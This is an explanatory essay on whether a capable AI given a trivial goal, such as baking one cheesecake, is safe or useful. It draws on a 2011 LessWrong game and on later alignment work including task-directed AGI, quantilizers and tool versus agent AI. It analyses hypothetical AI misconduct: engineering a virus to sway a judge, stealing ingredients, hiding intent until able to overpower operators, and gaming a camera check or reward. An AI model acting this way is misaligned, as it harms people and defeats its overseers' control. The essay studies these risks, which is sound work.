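# Is an AI with a trivial goal a harmless "intelligent rock" or a capable agent?

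## The cheesecake proposal and the terms of the dispute

In discussions of AI safety, a trivial goal is one with little at stake, such as making one cheesecake, though it may still be hard to achieve. People who think about AI risk disagree about whether an AI system with only a trivial goal is harmless. It can seem harmless because nothing it aims at matters much to anybody. They also disagree about whether such a system counts as an intelligent agent or is closer to an inert object with a computer inside.

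The cheesecake comes from *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 thread on LessWrong, a community website about reasoning and AI. The opening post dates from no later than 18 March 2011, the date of one of the comments. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI". The entry *friendly artificial intelligence* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines it as a superintelligence that produces good outcomes rather than harmful ones. From around 2015, researchers used the term "AI alignment" instead.

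*The Friendly AI Game* grew out of a London meet-up where someone suggested an AI that cared only about one small geographical area. Another participant, Cipergoth, pointed out that this AI would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving its area. He added that finding the flaws in such proposals made a fun game, and the opening post gave the rules. One player proposes a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers. Other players then explain why a superhuman intelligence with that function would do something hideous. For example, a player might propose an AI that wants only to answer yes-or-no questions correctly, and a critic would reply that it will need to convert the solar system into computing hardware to answer a hard one.

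The post's author gave three reasons for playing: it sounded like fun, it might persuade people that the Friendly AI problem is hard, and somebody might conceivably hit on a good idea. But the author would not consider a utility function safe just because nobody in the thread could break it, and refused in advance to endorse building one. In a footnote, the author worried that the game might backfire if players kept patching their proposals against known objections and came to think they could solve the whole problem by writing a long enough list of special cases.

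### The specification

In one entry, also listed in *All of moonbatmemehack's Comments + Replies*, moonbatmemehack proposed an AI that would make one reasonably good cheesecake, with a person as the judge of "reasonably good". The AI was to do this soon, using as little as possible of the resources people had made available to it, and without violating property laws. It would get no credit for further cheesecakes, for a cheesecake better than reasonably good, for raising the value of its resources in any other way, or for anything that happened after a long deadline of one year.

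The short deadline was about a day, and it was soft. Finishing in five hours was slightly better than finishing in six, the value fell steeply at the one-day mark, and a cheesecake that took more than 25 hours was only slightly better than none. A property-law violation was slightly worse than doing nothing, and it counted only if the local legal system judged it a violation within the year. The proposer supplied no numbers, but these remarks are enough to put the outcomes in order, from best to worst:

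1. a cheesecake that the judge accepts within a day, with a little extra credit for speed and economy;
2. a cheesecake that the judge accepts after more than 25 hours;
3. no cheesecake, and nothing else either;
4. a property-law violation that the legal system identifies within the year.

An order of outcomes does not yet settle what the AI would do, because no plan is certain to work. The usual tool here is expected utility, the average of the utility numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

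expected utility of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome under that plan × utility of the outcome)

A system that maximises expected utility chooses the plan with the highest average utility. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI scores 100 for a cheesecake on time, 1 for a late one, 0 for nothing and −1 for a violation (on the reading that a violation cancels the credit for the cake). The nearest shop has run out of cream cheese. Going to a more distant shop gives a 95% chance of finishing on time and a 5% chance of finishing late, for an expected utility of 95.05. Stealing the neighbour's cream cheese gives a 97% chance of finishing on time without a court finding out, and a 3% chance of a ruling against the AI within the year. The expected utility is 96.97, so the AI steals the cream cheese. If the penalty were −1,000, the theft would have an expected utility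 of only 67, and the AI would go to the more distant shop.

So the difference between "slightly worse than nothing" and "much worse than nothing" matters in the proposal. moonbatmemehack did not explain the choice of a light penalty. A heavy one would create its own problem, though, because an AI that stood to lose a great deal from an adverse ruling would have a strong reason to prevent any court from issuing one.

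The cheesecake goal is also close to bounded, meaning that a system can meet it in full and gain nothing from further effort. A second cheesecake earns no credit. The goal of the AI from the London meet-up was not bounded. It concerned only a small area, but the AI could always improve that area further, so it always had a use for more of the universe. The cheesecake goal is not fully bounded because it also rewards speed and low cost, and a system can nearly always save another minute or another cent. The proposer also left it unclear how many cents a minute is worth.

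The specification has a second half that is easy to pass over, and it matters as much as the first. moonbatmemehack assumed a world with remotely controllable humanoid robots, in which people are comfortable dealing with them. In that world the AI has:

- one humanoid robot;
- a kitchen;
- more money than the ingredients cost at a nearby grocery store;
- a line of communication to the person who will judge the cheesecake.

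The proposer added that the person judging the cheesecake may provide other resources if the AI asks for them, and that the AI may influence this person's judgement. Both concessions are generous to the critics. If the goal is a cheesecake that a person *judges* to be reasonably good, the AI can reach it by improving the cake or by influencing the person. An anonymous critic proposed a plan of the second kind, which involved an engineered virus.

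As an alternative, the proposer suggested a world with thousands of similar systems, all named Marvin and each making a different pastry. Nobody in the thread took up this version.

### The rock

The rock entered the thread before the cheesecake did. A user called Costanza liked the game but thought that it needed firmer rules, among them one on whether players earn points "merely for avoiding disaster". If they do, Costanza observed in *The Friendly AI Game*, there is a cheap way to win. The player proposes an AI that maximises its utility by staying completely inert, and gets "an extremely expensive sentient rock". (Another user, endoself, doubted that even this was easy to specify. Telling a machine to change nothing requires telling it which changes matter, and that depends on human ideas of what matters.)

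Manfred's reply to the cheesecake entry seems to pick up this earlier remark. Manfred wrote that the proposal falls under "the 'intelligent rock' category" and is "not friendly, only harmless because of the minor nature of its goals". Read alongside Costanza's complaint, the reply is a judgment about whether the entry earns points. The game requires a Friendly AI, and the cheesecake machine falls short because it is only harmless.

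Manfred uses the label differently from Costanza. Both rocks are harmless, but Costanza's does nothing, while Manfred's goes shopping, operates an oven and talks to people. "Intelligent rock" in Manfred's sense therefore means a system that is harmless only because its goal is minor. Manfred did not think every goal that can be stated in a line is minor. When another player proposed an AI that would send an enormous number of bitcoins to a certain account, Manfred answered that an AI with any sense of urgency might wreck a few supercomputers or turn its whole surroundings into computer. (Another user, wedrifid, pointed out that extra computing power does not speed up the creation of bitcoins, and Manfred conceded the point.) The cheesecake goal was presumably "minor" because it takes so little to get a cheesecake.

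moonbatmemehack gave two answers. One was that "the minor nature of its goals is the whole point". The AI is not supposed to behave well out of sympathy with human values. It behaves well because "the thing we actually want it to do really is the best way" to reach the goal it has. This is a stronger claim than it may look. It says that of all the plans open to a superhuman system with a robot, some money and a persuadable judge, honest baking comes out on top. Somebody who finds a single plan that scores better has refuted it, whether or not that plan does any damage.

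The proposer's other answer was that making a cheesecake is not a trivial goal for an AI. It takes more than telling a spoon from a fork, which the proposer already considered difficult, so a system that can do it is surely more than an intelligent rock. Manfred had said that little was at stake, and the proposer replied that the work was hard, so they were addressing different questions. Both claims are probably true. How hard the work is for a robot is an empirical question, and a good deal of evidence has come in since 2011.

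### Narrow, small and cut off

The proposed cheesecake AI is a general system with a small goal, unlike a dishwasher or a chess program, which does only one thing. The entry calls it "the AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, and the rules of the game had players assume a superhuman intelligence in any case. An AI is general if it is competent across most of the tasks people can do, and narrow if it is competent in only one domain or at one kind of task, whatever its goal. The cheesecake AI could presumably do many other things, but it has been given no reason to do them for their own sake.

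Calling an AI an "intelligent rock" suggests that it is limited. A system can be limited in at least three ways: what it is competent at, how much its goal demands, and what it can reach. It can have any one of these limits without the other two.

A program that trades shares can be narrow only in its competence. It is good at nothing but trading, yet its goal is to make as much profit as it can, which has no natural stopping point, and it has a live connection to the market and a large sum of other people's money.

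The case is quite different when only the goal is small. Suppose someone tells a general AI with free access to a company's network and bank account to order one birthday card. The request is tiny, but the AI has the ability and the means to do nearly anything an employee could.

An AI could have general intelligence and an ambitious goal but limited access to the world. For example, it might be working on a cure for every form of cancer on a computer with no network connection, with one printed page a day as its only output.

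The cheesecake AI most resembles the birthday card example. Its stated resources are modest (one robot, one kitchen and some cash), but the judge may provide "other resources if requested", so the list is open-ended.

People do confuse these things, as they did elsewhere in *The Friendly AI Game*. A user called cousin_it proposed an AI that lives in a simulated universe, knows of no other universe, and writes the answer to a mathematical question in an agreed place. Kaj_Sotala objected that this sounded like a theorem-prover. When cousin_it replied that an AI in a simulated universe can be just as intelligent as one in the real world, Kaj_Sotala called the proposal "narrow AI", but granted that more information could make it a broad one. That concession undermines the label, because a system that needs only more information to do a wide range of tasks is already broadly competent and lacks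 only knowledge of the world.

Capability and access are worth distinguishing. Capability is what a system can bring about when it tries, or when someone directs it to. Access is the set of tools, machines, money, networks and people that it can act through. A capable system may persuade people to give it more access, and in the cheesecake proposal it can talk to the judge. Limited access doesn't guarantee safety either. Another user, prase, noted that an AI that only answers questions could still tell a villain how to destroy the world.

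### Where the parties stand

An agent is a system whose actions are well explained by a goal, and would change if they no longer served it. A rock on a hillside is not an agent, but the cheesecake robot presumably would be, since it would go to another shop if the first had no cream cheese. An instrumental goal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. Getting money and staying switched on help with many goals, and even making a cheesecake involves some instrumental goals, such as buying eggs and keeping the robot's battery charged. Task scope means the actions a system is authorized to take in doing its task. moonbatmemehack's entry ranks results and penalizes one class of legal violation, but doesn't otherwise specify what the AI may do along the way.

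Manfred thinks a small goal makes a system harmless but does nothing else for it, so the cheesecake AI doesn't bring anyone closer to a Friendly AI. The proposer thinks giving a capable system a small, carefully limited task is a sound way to get what one wants from it. The anonymous critic argues that a small goal doesn't limit the means a system uses to reach it, so a capable system could do enormous damage while trying to make a cheesecake.

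The dispute over the word "rock" is more prominent, but Manfred and the proposer agree that the AI is safe and disagree about whether that safety is worth anything. The critic denies that it is safe. If the critic is right, Manfred's label is also wrong, and in the more dangerous direction, because people who accept it would relax about a machine based on its goal alone.

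## The case that a small goal only makes a system harmless

Manfred's verdict on the cheesecake AI ran to one sentence, with no argument behind it. A good argument does exist, and other players in *The Friendly AI Game* supplied most of its parts. It concludes that a system which is safe because it wants little teaches nobody how to make a useful system safe. In steps:

1. A machine that does nothing is already safe, so safety alone is cheap.
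2. A machine with a minor goal is safe for nearly the same reason, because it has little cause to do anything much.
3. This kind of safety runs out as people ask for more, because a bigger request gives the machine reasons to do bigger things.
4. People will ask for more. Nobody builds a superhuman intelligence for the sake of a cheesecake.
5. So the safety will be gone by the time anyone needs it, and the cheesecake will not have taught them what to replace it with.

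Few people would dispute that an inert machine is safe, but the players treated building one as a loss. When Alexandros proposed an AI that does nothing its designer wouldn't approve of, Johnicholas's whole objection was "The AI doesn't do anything." DavidAgain suggested hiding safety rules in files that the AI never reads, and shutting the AI down as soon as it broke one. endoself expected it to break a rule almost at once, and asked whether this was like "ensuring friendliness by not plugging your AI in".

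This case depends mostly on the claim that the system stops being safe when it gets a larger goal. If the owner of the cheesecake robot next asked it to run every hospital kitchen in the country as cheaply as possible, it would have a use for suppliers, staff and a lot of money, and a reason to avoid being switched off.

Dorikka, one of the players, proposed an AI that deposits $100 in a certain bank account and then shuts down. Under questioning, Dorikka conceded that if the AI could find no ordinary way to deposit the money, it would pose much the same problems as one with an unlimited goal: "The task has to be easy for it to be an interesting problem." So the safety of Dorikka's design depends on the task being easy for the machine. Dorikka doesn't claim that the same shutdown rule would protect anyone if the task were hard, such as curing a disease that nobody understands.

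Another entry had the same problem. jimrandomh proposed putting the AI in a simulated world with a hidden switch that gives it the highest possible score and halts the simulation. The instructions for finding the switch would be outside the simulation, so an AI that escaped would read them, go back in and turn itself off. Giles replied that the AI would halt at once without doing anything useful if escape were too easy, and if it were too hard, the AI would start researching other ways to find the switch and might create an unfriendly AI in the process. jimrandomh then proposed awarding the same top score for completing an assigned task. But Kaj_Sotala had already pointed out that this is only a complicated way of giving an AI goals, and the game was about how to do that safely.

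In a plausible story by prase, people come to ask more of an AI that at first answers only formal yes-or-no questions. After years of excellent answers, they trust it enough to ask looser questions, such as how to maximise human utility, and they follow its advice. But the safety checks have missed a mistake in the definition of human utility. Nobody in the story is especially reckless, but they rely on the AI's good record on small questions, which is poor evidence about how large ones will go.

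### "Wimpy" AIs and their imitators

Giles had a more general objection to what he called "wimpy" AIs, such as one whose only contact with the world is to output a correct proof of a particular theorem. He wrote that its achievements would be so impressive that a community would build its own AI "without any of that boring safety crap". No limit on the first AI's goal could prevent the damage, because someone else's AI would cause it.

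This helps Manfred less than it seems to. If Giles is right, building a wimpy AI isn't harmless once we count its effect on the people watching. The objection also depends on the AI being impressive, because few people will imitate a machine that nobody admires. A critic could reply that a demonstration may impress people even when its product is worthless. A robot that shops, bakes a cake and negotiates with a judge would show a competitor that general AI is possible. That seems right to copycat builders and investors, but it is a point about publicity and competition that would apply equally to a fully Friendly AI.

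### What a sealed-off problem solver is good for

Kaj_Sotala complained that cousin_it's AI in a simulated universe sounded like a theorem-prover, and asked how it could be useful for any of the tasks people want a general AI for. cousin_it granted that nobody could ask it directly to feed hungry children, but thought there were many other options. Kaj_Sotala replied that without information about the world, it couldn't explain how to make a lot of money, translate a book into Finnish that a native speaker would accept, or work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

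cousin_it had wanted short proofs of theorems and a fast method for solving a large class of logic problems. Wei Dai, another participant, asked why one wouldn't simply run a theorem-prover, which is relatively simple and sure to lack consciousness. cousin_it replied that an AI in a simulated universe could improve itself and so overtake the theorem-provers of the day. Wei Dai answered that a theorem-prover could do that too, by writing a provably better one and handing control to it. cousin_it's remaining defence was that a simulated universe gives precise meaning to "actions" and "utility functions", which is a point about elegance of design. Kaj_Sotala had the stronger argument about usefulness for everyday tasks. But neither critic showed that powerful mathematics is useless, and a fast method for those logic problems would be very valuable.

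Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents an extreme version of the same idea in a dialogue. Alice suggests an AI that only answers questions. Bob finds a danger, so Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon. Bob finds another, so she surrounds it with layers of simulation, then limits its answers to a few bits. In the final design, the AI can only output proofs, from the standard axioms of set theory, of theorems that people chose in advance. A separate program checks each proof and reports only 1 or 0. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless. Alice says that it could settle whether a famous conjecture is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

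Bob's better point is that safety researchers rarely know which theorem they want proved, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. If Alice lets the AI suggest theorems as well, it regains a rich channel for influencing people, and Bob's worries return. Each restriction has made the AI somewhat less useful to her, and she can recover that usefulness only by lifting the restriction.

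*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes a much bigger role for machine proofs. It argues that advances in automated theorem-proving, together with research into the inner workings of trained AI systems, could make it increasingly routine to build provably safe AGI and infrastructure. The proposal hasn't been carried out, but it gives Alice an answer to Bob's question. It leaves open who will formally define "safe" for an AI or a power grid. A proof machine can't help much until somebody does, which is very close to Bob's complaint about theorems.

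### The weak system in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky made the argument again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He writes that developers can't build a very weak system, which is safe because it is weak, and "declare victory". His example of a harmless object is a sponge, which he says won't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, when it catches up with the leader.

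The argument depends on competition. AI chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving, so Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He gives no data for these figures. An agreement among the leaders to hold back would only delay this, so he concludes that the first developers must use their AGI for a "pivotal act" ("pivotal use" in MIRI's revised copy), an action powerful enough to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act must be.

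Yudkowsky thinks a weak system couldn't do something like that. If people were capable of the job, they could do it today without AI. Otherwise, the AI must work out things that people couldn't, and an AI that capable is no longer weak enough to be safe. He thinks checking its plan first doesn't help either, because an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in that domain.

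He also argues that weak systems are not a good guide to strong ones, because many problems will not appear naturally until a system is capable enough to be dangerous. For instance, an AI might consider overpowering its operators only once it expected to succeed, and it could behave faultlessly in the kitchen until then. This is the best support for the claim that we can learn nothing from the cheesecake.

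Still, Yudkowsky's sponge is safe because it can't do much, whereas Manfred's rock, the cheesecake AI, is capable but has only a small goal. The point about competitors applies to both, since neither would stop other people from building their own AI. The point about weak systems doesn't apply to the cheesecake AI. If people sent a superhuman AI on a kitchen errand, and it did the errand and nothing else, they would have directed a dangerous machine at a chosen task and survived. Manfred could answer that it behaved only because the errand was easy. The next step would then be to try harder errands and see how far the good behaviour lasts, which would be risky but informative.

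The standard of success had also changed by 2022. Manfred complained that the cheesecake AI was "not friendly". Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Such a machine need not share any human values, so by this standard the cheesecake AI falls short only because making a cheesecake is too small a task.

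### Two assumptions

The argument assumes that a safety method counts only if it works on a system strong enough to stop all the others. Many specialists reject this. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects unattributed comments from eight safety researchers at the AI company DeepMind. Two comments supported the claim that narrow AI is insufficient, one of them only on the assumption that the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI. Three researchers disagreed. One thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate, and two said that the field should work out how to reduce the risk with "somewhat-narrow systems", though they called this an unsolved problem.

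The need for a pivotal act was among the claims the group disputed most. One member thought an AGI would do more good by explaining the risks, devising better regulation or improving alignment research. Another noted, about checking plans, that verifying an answer is easier than producing one. These are the opinions of eight people at one company, and they don't show that such alternatives would work. But the same group largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, so people can accept much of Yudkowsky's case and still reject the inference that a pivotal act is needed.

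Much depends on whether governments and companies can cooperate. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, written partly in response to *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that even if there were a consensus about the risk, the world might well respond in "a totally unproductive way". If he is right, a plan that relies on limited AI and good regulation is also in some difficulty.

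If the assumption fails, a system that is safe only for modest work is still worth having, because it could give people more time or help them understand stronger systems. In the thread, for example, Wei Dai proposed a program that would use a model of a volunteer's mind to print short, insightful statements for a Friendly AI team to discuss. An anonymous critic objected that it was neither friendly nor generally intelligent. Wei Dai agreed that it didn't fit the rules, and described it as a relatively safe way for the team to use a lot of computing power to make progress. The game had no way to score an entry that solved nothing by itself but might help the people working on the problem.

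The argument also assumes that useful work can't be divided into small tasks. If it can, people may ask for far more in total without asking any one system for anything more ambitious than a cheesecake, and the systems won't necessarily become unsafe.

### Harmless, and no solution

Manfred makes two claims that need different evidence. "This is harmless" is about what the machine would do, while "This solves nothing" is about what people could achieve with it or learn from it. moonbatmemehack accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Giles could agree that a wimpy AI does no damage itself and still oppose building one.

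The argument above supports "this solves nothing" but not "this is harmless", because it assumes that a minor goal gives a machine little reason to do much. The anonymous critic who raised the virus example rejects that assumption.

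## The case for giving capable systems small tasks

moonbatmemehack's idea was that the AI needn't care about anybody, as long as the thing people want done is also the best way to reach its goal. People rely on this with one another. A courier who earns a fee per parcel may have no feelings about the customers, but the parcels arrive because delivering them is the simplest way to earn the fee. The arrangement breaks down if marking a parcel "delivered" and dropping it in a hedge pays just as well. The designer's job is therefore to make honest work pay best, and most clauses of the cheesecake specification make some dishonest or excessive plan less attractive.

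### The utility function, clause by clause

One way to write the proposer's goal as a formula is:

U = Q × B(t) − k × C, if no court finds a property-law violation within the year

U = −p, if a court does find one

Q is 1 if the judge accepts a cheesecake within the year, and 0 otherwise. B(t) is the credit for finishing after t hours, which falls steeply around hour 24. C is the cost in dollars of the resources the AI uses, k is the number of points it loses per dollar, and p is the small penalty for breaking the law.

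Because Q can't exceed 1, the AI has no reason to keep baking or to perfect the recipe. An AI that scored a point for every cheesecake could raise its score by using every dairy farm on Earth. The formula also doesn't reward making money, so the AI won't invest its grocery budget.

The short deadline makes slow plans nearly worthless. Designing a better robot or buying up a supermarket chain might make success more certain, but the credit would be nearly gone by the time the AI had finished. Because of the one-year limit, the AI gains nothing from power it might hold in the second year, so it has no reason to secure its future. The drawback is that it also loses nothing if its actions cause a disaster in the second year.

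The cost term discourages waste, such as buying ten brands of cream cheese to be sure of one good one. But it covers only the resources that people made available to the AI, so it doesn't discourage taking the neighbour's cream cheese. The legal penalty is meant to discourage that, at least when the AI expects a court to find out.

These terms can conflict. The proposer wanted a late cheesecake to be slightly better than none. Suppose a late one scores 1 point and the ingredients cost $10. Then k must be less than 0.1 points per dollar, or the AI would rather do nothing than finish late. But if a cheesecake on time scores 100 points, a k that low wouldn't stop the AI from spending another $990 to avoid being late, though it might run out of money first.

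The clauses hold up better against the anonymous critic's virus. In *The Friendly AI Game*, the critic imagined an AI that engineers a virus to change the judge's mind, so that the judge finds its cheesecake satisfactory. The virus kills everyone after the deadline, when the outcome no longer matters to the AI. moonbatmemehack replied that, under the specification, the AI would still have to make a cheesecake, if only a bad one. The proposer estimated that this takes no more than an hour, so the AI would have to create the virus, infect the judge and wait for it to work within that hour. The virus would also have to use fewer resources than the AI saved by making a bad cheesecake instead of a decent one. And it would have to go undetected for a year, since the proposer took infecting people to be a violation. moonbatmemehack pointed out that the AI gains nothing from anybody's death and doubted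 that the scenario adds much to the risk of human extinction, but didn't call the plan impossible.

The point about cost is the strongest of these, because infecting somebody isn't obviously a property crime and a light penalty may not deter the AI anyway. Engineering a virus would cost far more than the few dollars it saves on ingredients. The reply relies on honest baking being quick and very likely to succeed, so it would be weaker if the judge had rejected many earlier cheesecakes.

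It also covers only one plan. Each clause guards against temptations the proposer thought of, and a superhuman AI could presumably think of others. Later researchers have looked for limits that don't depend on listing temptations in advance.

### Just painting the cars pink

Yudkowsky's version of the small-task idea is task-directed AGI. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained AI alignment and mathematics, describes it as an AGI that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users. The alternative is an AGI that makes its own long-term plans and runs open-ended operations.

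The page gives several reasons why a task-directed AGI might be safer. It can ask its users what they meant, before or during the task. The task has an end and needs only limited space, time and effort. The AGI can be less powerful, since it doesn't need every possible ability to do a limited job. And if the users can choose one very valuable task, finding a safe way to do it may be easier than specifying everything that people value.

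The example task is to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The difficulty is getting an AI to do only that. It might paint everything pink to be sure it hasn't missed a car. It might use white paint, which is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. It might build tiny machines that do the job and then keep copying themselves. A safe system would do none of these things, and it wouldn't run over people in its way. It would have an abort button that also switched off any machines it had built, and it would ask before developing new technology or taking control of more resources.

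One proposed safeguard is low impact, which means having an AI avoid all large effects that its task doesn't need. An AI asked to fill a cauldron, for example, might build a self-replicating robot that fills the cauldron and then floods the surrounding towns. A low-impact rule is meant to prevent this without the designers having to teach the AI everything that is bad. Arbital presents this as a hope that "big" will be easier to define than "bad", which depends on all the details of what people value. The cheesecake AI's cost term counts only effects on its own budget, and a low-impact rule would add effects on the neighbours.

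But a literal-minded AI might satisfy the rule in terrible ways. It could freeze everything around it so that nothing changes, or alter people's brains so that they don't notice what it has done. It could also cancel out the benefits of its work. For instance, after feeding a hungry guest, it might make sure the guest was just as hungry an hour later, because the guest would have been hungry then without the cheesecake.

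Another safeguard is conservative planning, in which the AI prefers plans that resemble ones people have already approved or that already happen in its surroundings. An AI that had seen people make burritos would cook one, even if it could assemble one from molecules. It also wouldn't engineer a virus to get a cheesecake accepted, because no cook it had learned from would have done so. The AI can be equally cautious about what counts as meeting its goal. Suppose it has to learn a category from examples, with 3, 5, 13 and 19 inside it and 4, 14 and 28 outside. "All odd numbers" fits, but "all primes between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers that nobody has checked. An AI that draws its categories narrowly would make its twenty-first burrito very much like the first twenty, without anyone having to show it a poisoned burrito and label it bad.

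Neither safeguard sets a point at which an AI should stop trying. An AI that paints one car while minimising its impact might go to extraordinary lengths to reduce that impact from very little to almost nothing. The designers want "mild optimization", in which the AI does the job reasonably well, keeps side effects reasonably small, and stops. Arbital lists this as an open problem. The obvious solution, a satisficer that accepts any plan whose expected utility is good enough, doesn't rule out turning itself into a maximiser or building one, since such a plan is also good enough.

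A critic in the discussion below the page would rather have AIs learn these limits than have researchers define them one at a time. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn from the rejections. The critic also repeated a story about a robot that had been shown how to put a block into a slot and trained to recognise success. The robot held the block far from the slot, where it appeared on camera to be inside. The researchers apparently fixed this by giving the robot information about the position of its joints. Better information solved the problem, as the critic would expect, but the researchers could see the block and knew that something was wrong. Someone replied to the critic that a system might learn a concept perfectly in tests that resemble its training, but this wouldn't show what it would do once it was far more capable.

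### Choosing among ordinary actions

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces a more mathematical form of mild optimization. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, and the paper's author, Jessica Taylor, was a research fellow there. Her starting point is that a maximiser exploits whatever its utility function leaves out. An AI that has to make money on the stock market, for example, may not care whether it causes a crash. She proposes a "quantilizer", which works like this:

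1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things people might do in the situation, weighted by how likely they are to do them.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the best fraction q, for example the top 10%.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the original weights.

With q = 1, the system imitates people. As q approaches zero, it moves toward choosing the best action anyone might have taken.

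The safety guarantee follows from the last two steps. When the quantilizer discards 90% of the distribution, each remaining action becomes ten times as likely as before, and the discarded ones become impossible. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people. If harm can't be negative, this gives:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary behaviour

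Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to get a cheesecake. One of them, a very fast method involving a blowtorch, does $10,000 of damage, and the others do none. Suppose also that the utility function ignores the damage, so the blowtorch method ranks first.

| How the system chooses | Chance of using the blowtorch | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 1 in 1,000 | $10 |
| Picks from the top 10% | 1 in 100 | $100 |
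| Picks from the top 1% | 1 in 10 | $1,000 |
| Always picks the best | certain | $10,000 |

This is the worst case that the guarantee allows. If the blowtorch ranked near the bottom, a quantilizer would never use it.

The system doesn't need to know that blowtorches are dangerous. If one person in a trillion would try to win over a cheesecake judge by engineering a virus, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would do it at most once in ten billion attempts, even if nobody had thought of the virus in advance. MIRI also suggests that a quantilizer can avoid the satisficer's loophole of handing the job to a maximiser. Doing so might score very well, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if people rarely do.

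The guarantee is weaker when the task is hard. If one plan in a billion would cure a certain disease, q has to be around one in a billion before the quantilizer is likely to pick that plan. The guarantee then allows up to about a billion times the ordinary harm. Quantilizers are therefore much better suited to tasks like making a cheesecake than to the hard tasks people might want a superhuman AI to do, which gives some support to Manfred's side.

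Taylor found other limits. A quantilizer's behavior depends heavily on the choice of ordinary actions, and quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the risk of harm can multiply with each step. If a system picks from the top 10% of actions at each of three steps, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as likely as it was among people.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three simulated tasks where the system's score differed from what the designer wanted. A car stuck between two hills had to reach a finish line, but scored points for being further to the right. A one-legged robot had to hop forward, but scored points for leaning forward. A pinball player scored the usual points, but the designer did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The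 quantilizers learned from the best-scoring of several hundred or several thousand human attempts.

In all three tasks, systems that maximised the given score did well on it but badly at the real task, where the quantilizers beat them. In the hopping task, a quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of attempts also did substantially better than plain imitation, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract overstates these results by claiming that quantilization outperforms the baselines. Carey also expected from the theory that the best results would come in pinball, where the guarantee applies, but they came in the hopping task. One possible reason is that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, while the trained systems only approximated one. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximising, but they don't show that it's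 worth doing when one could simply copy people.

### Many small services

Manfred's argument is weaker when people can divide a large job into small ones. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a very large share of work could be divided this way. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which general intelligence belongs to a collection of systems that each do particular tasks. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can keep expanding without any single system that can do everything. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role here as "general" does in AGI. His proposal still includes agents, but they are products for particular purposes and don't run the whole collection.

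His main example is a translation system, which takes in one text, produces another and is finished. It might translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, and it could be superhuman at all three. But if its developers train it for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate, because the knowledge doesn't give it other goals, such as bringing down a government.

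Drexler supports this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite it as a warning that a brilliant AI could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that a brilliant AI could equally have a bounded one. He argues that instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, are closely linked to final goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future. A system that only has to finish the current document has little use for them, however intelligent it is. This is the best theoretical support for the proposer's view, although it shows only that such a system is possible.

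The proposer's alternative world, with its thousands of pastry-making AIs called Marvin, looks like a small version of Drexler's. One Marvin makes éclairs, another makes strudel, and together they can supply a city without any of them having a large goal. But every Marvin is an AGI that happens to have a small task, whereas Drexler's translator needn't be able to do anything except translate. If someone changed an éclair-making Marvin's goal, it could presumably run a bank. The translator would need rebuilding to do that. Drexler's version is safer in this respect, and a stable product with one purpose is also easier to test before anyone relies on it.

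Giving each system a small goal doesn't guarantee that a group of them will behave well. Each Marvin wants its pastry within a day, and they may all need the same eggs and ovens. The last Marvin in the queue could then have a reason to push in, even though it would have plenty of eggs if it were the only one. Drexler accepts that organisations and societies may be drawn towards instrumental goals, as may high-level agents in some applications.

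### Will the tools stay tools?

The main objection to these proposals is that nobody will stick to them. It grew out of a debate about "tool AI", an idea that Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward in 2011. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and lets the user decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would start driving. Karnofsky thought that even an AGI could work as a tool, and would be far safer if it did.

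Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that agents will beat tools in the market, because people want to reach their destination rather than just get good directions. A person who has to approve every action also slows the system down. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading program spends on each decision, improving the rest of the program can at most double its speed. Human oversight may not add much safety either. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, the human at first improved the computer's play. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

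Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each problem and which experiments to try. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool's performance, because it can refrain from acting when actions don't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain, and it doesn't address safety.

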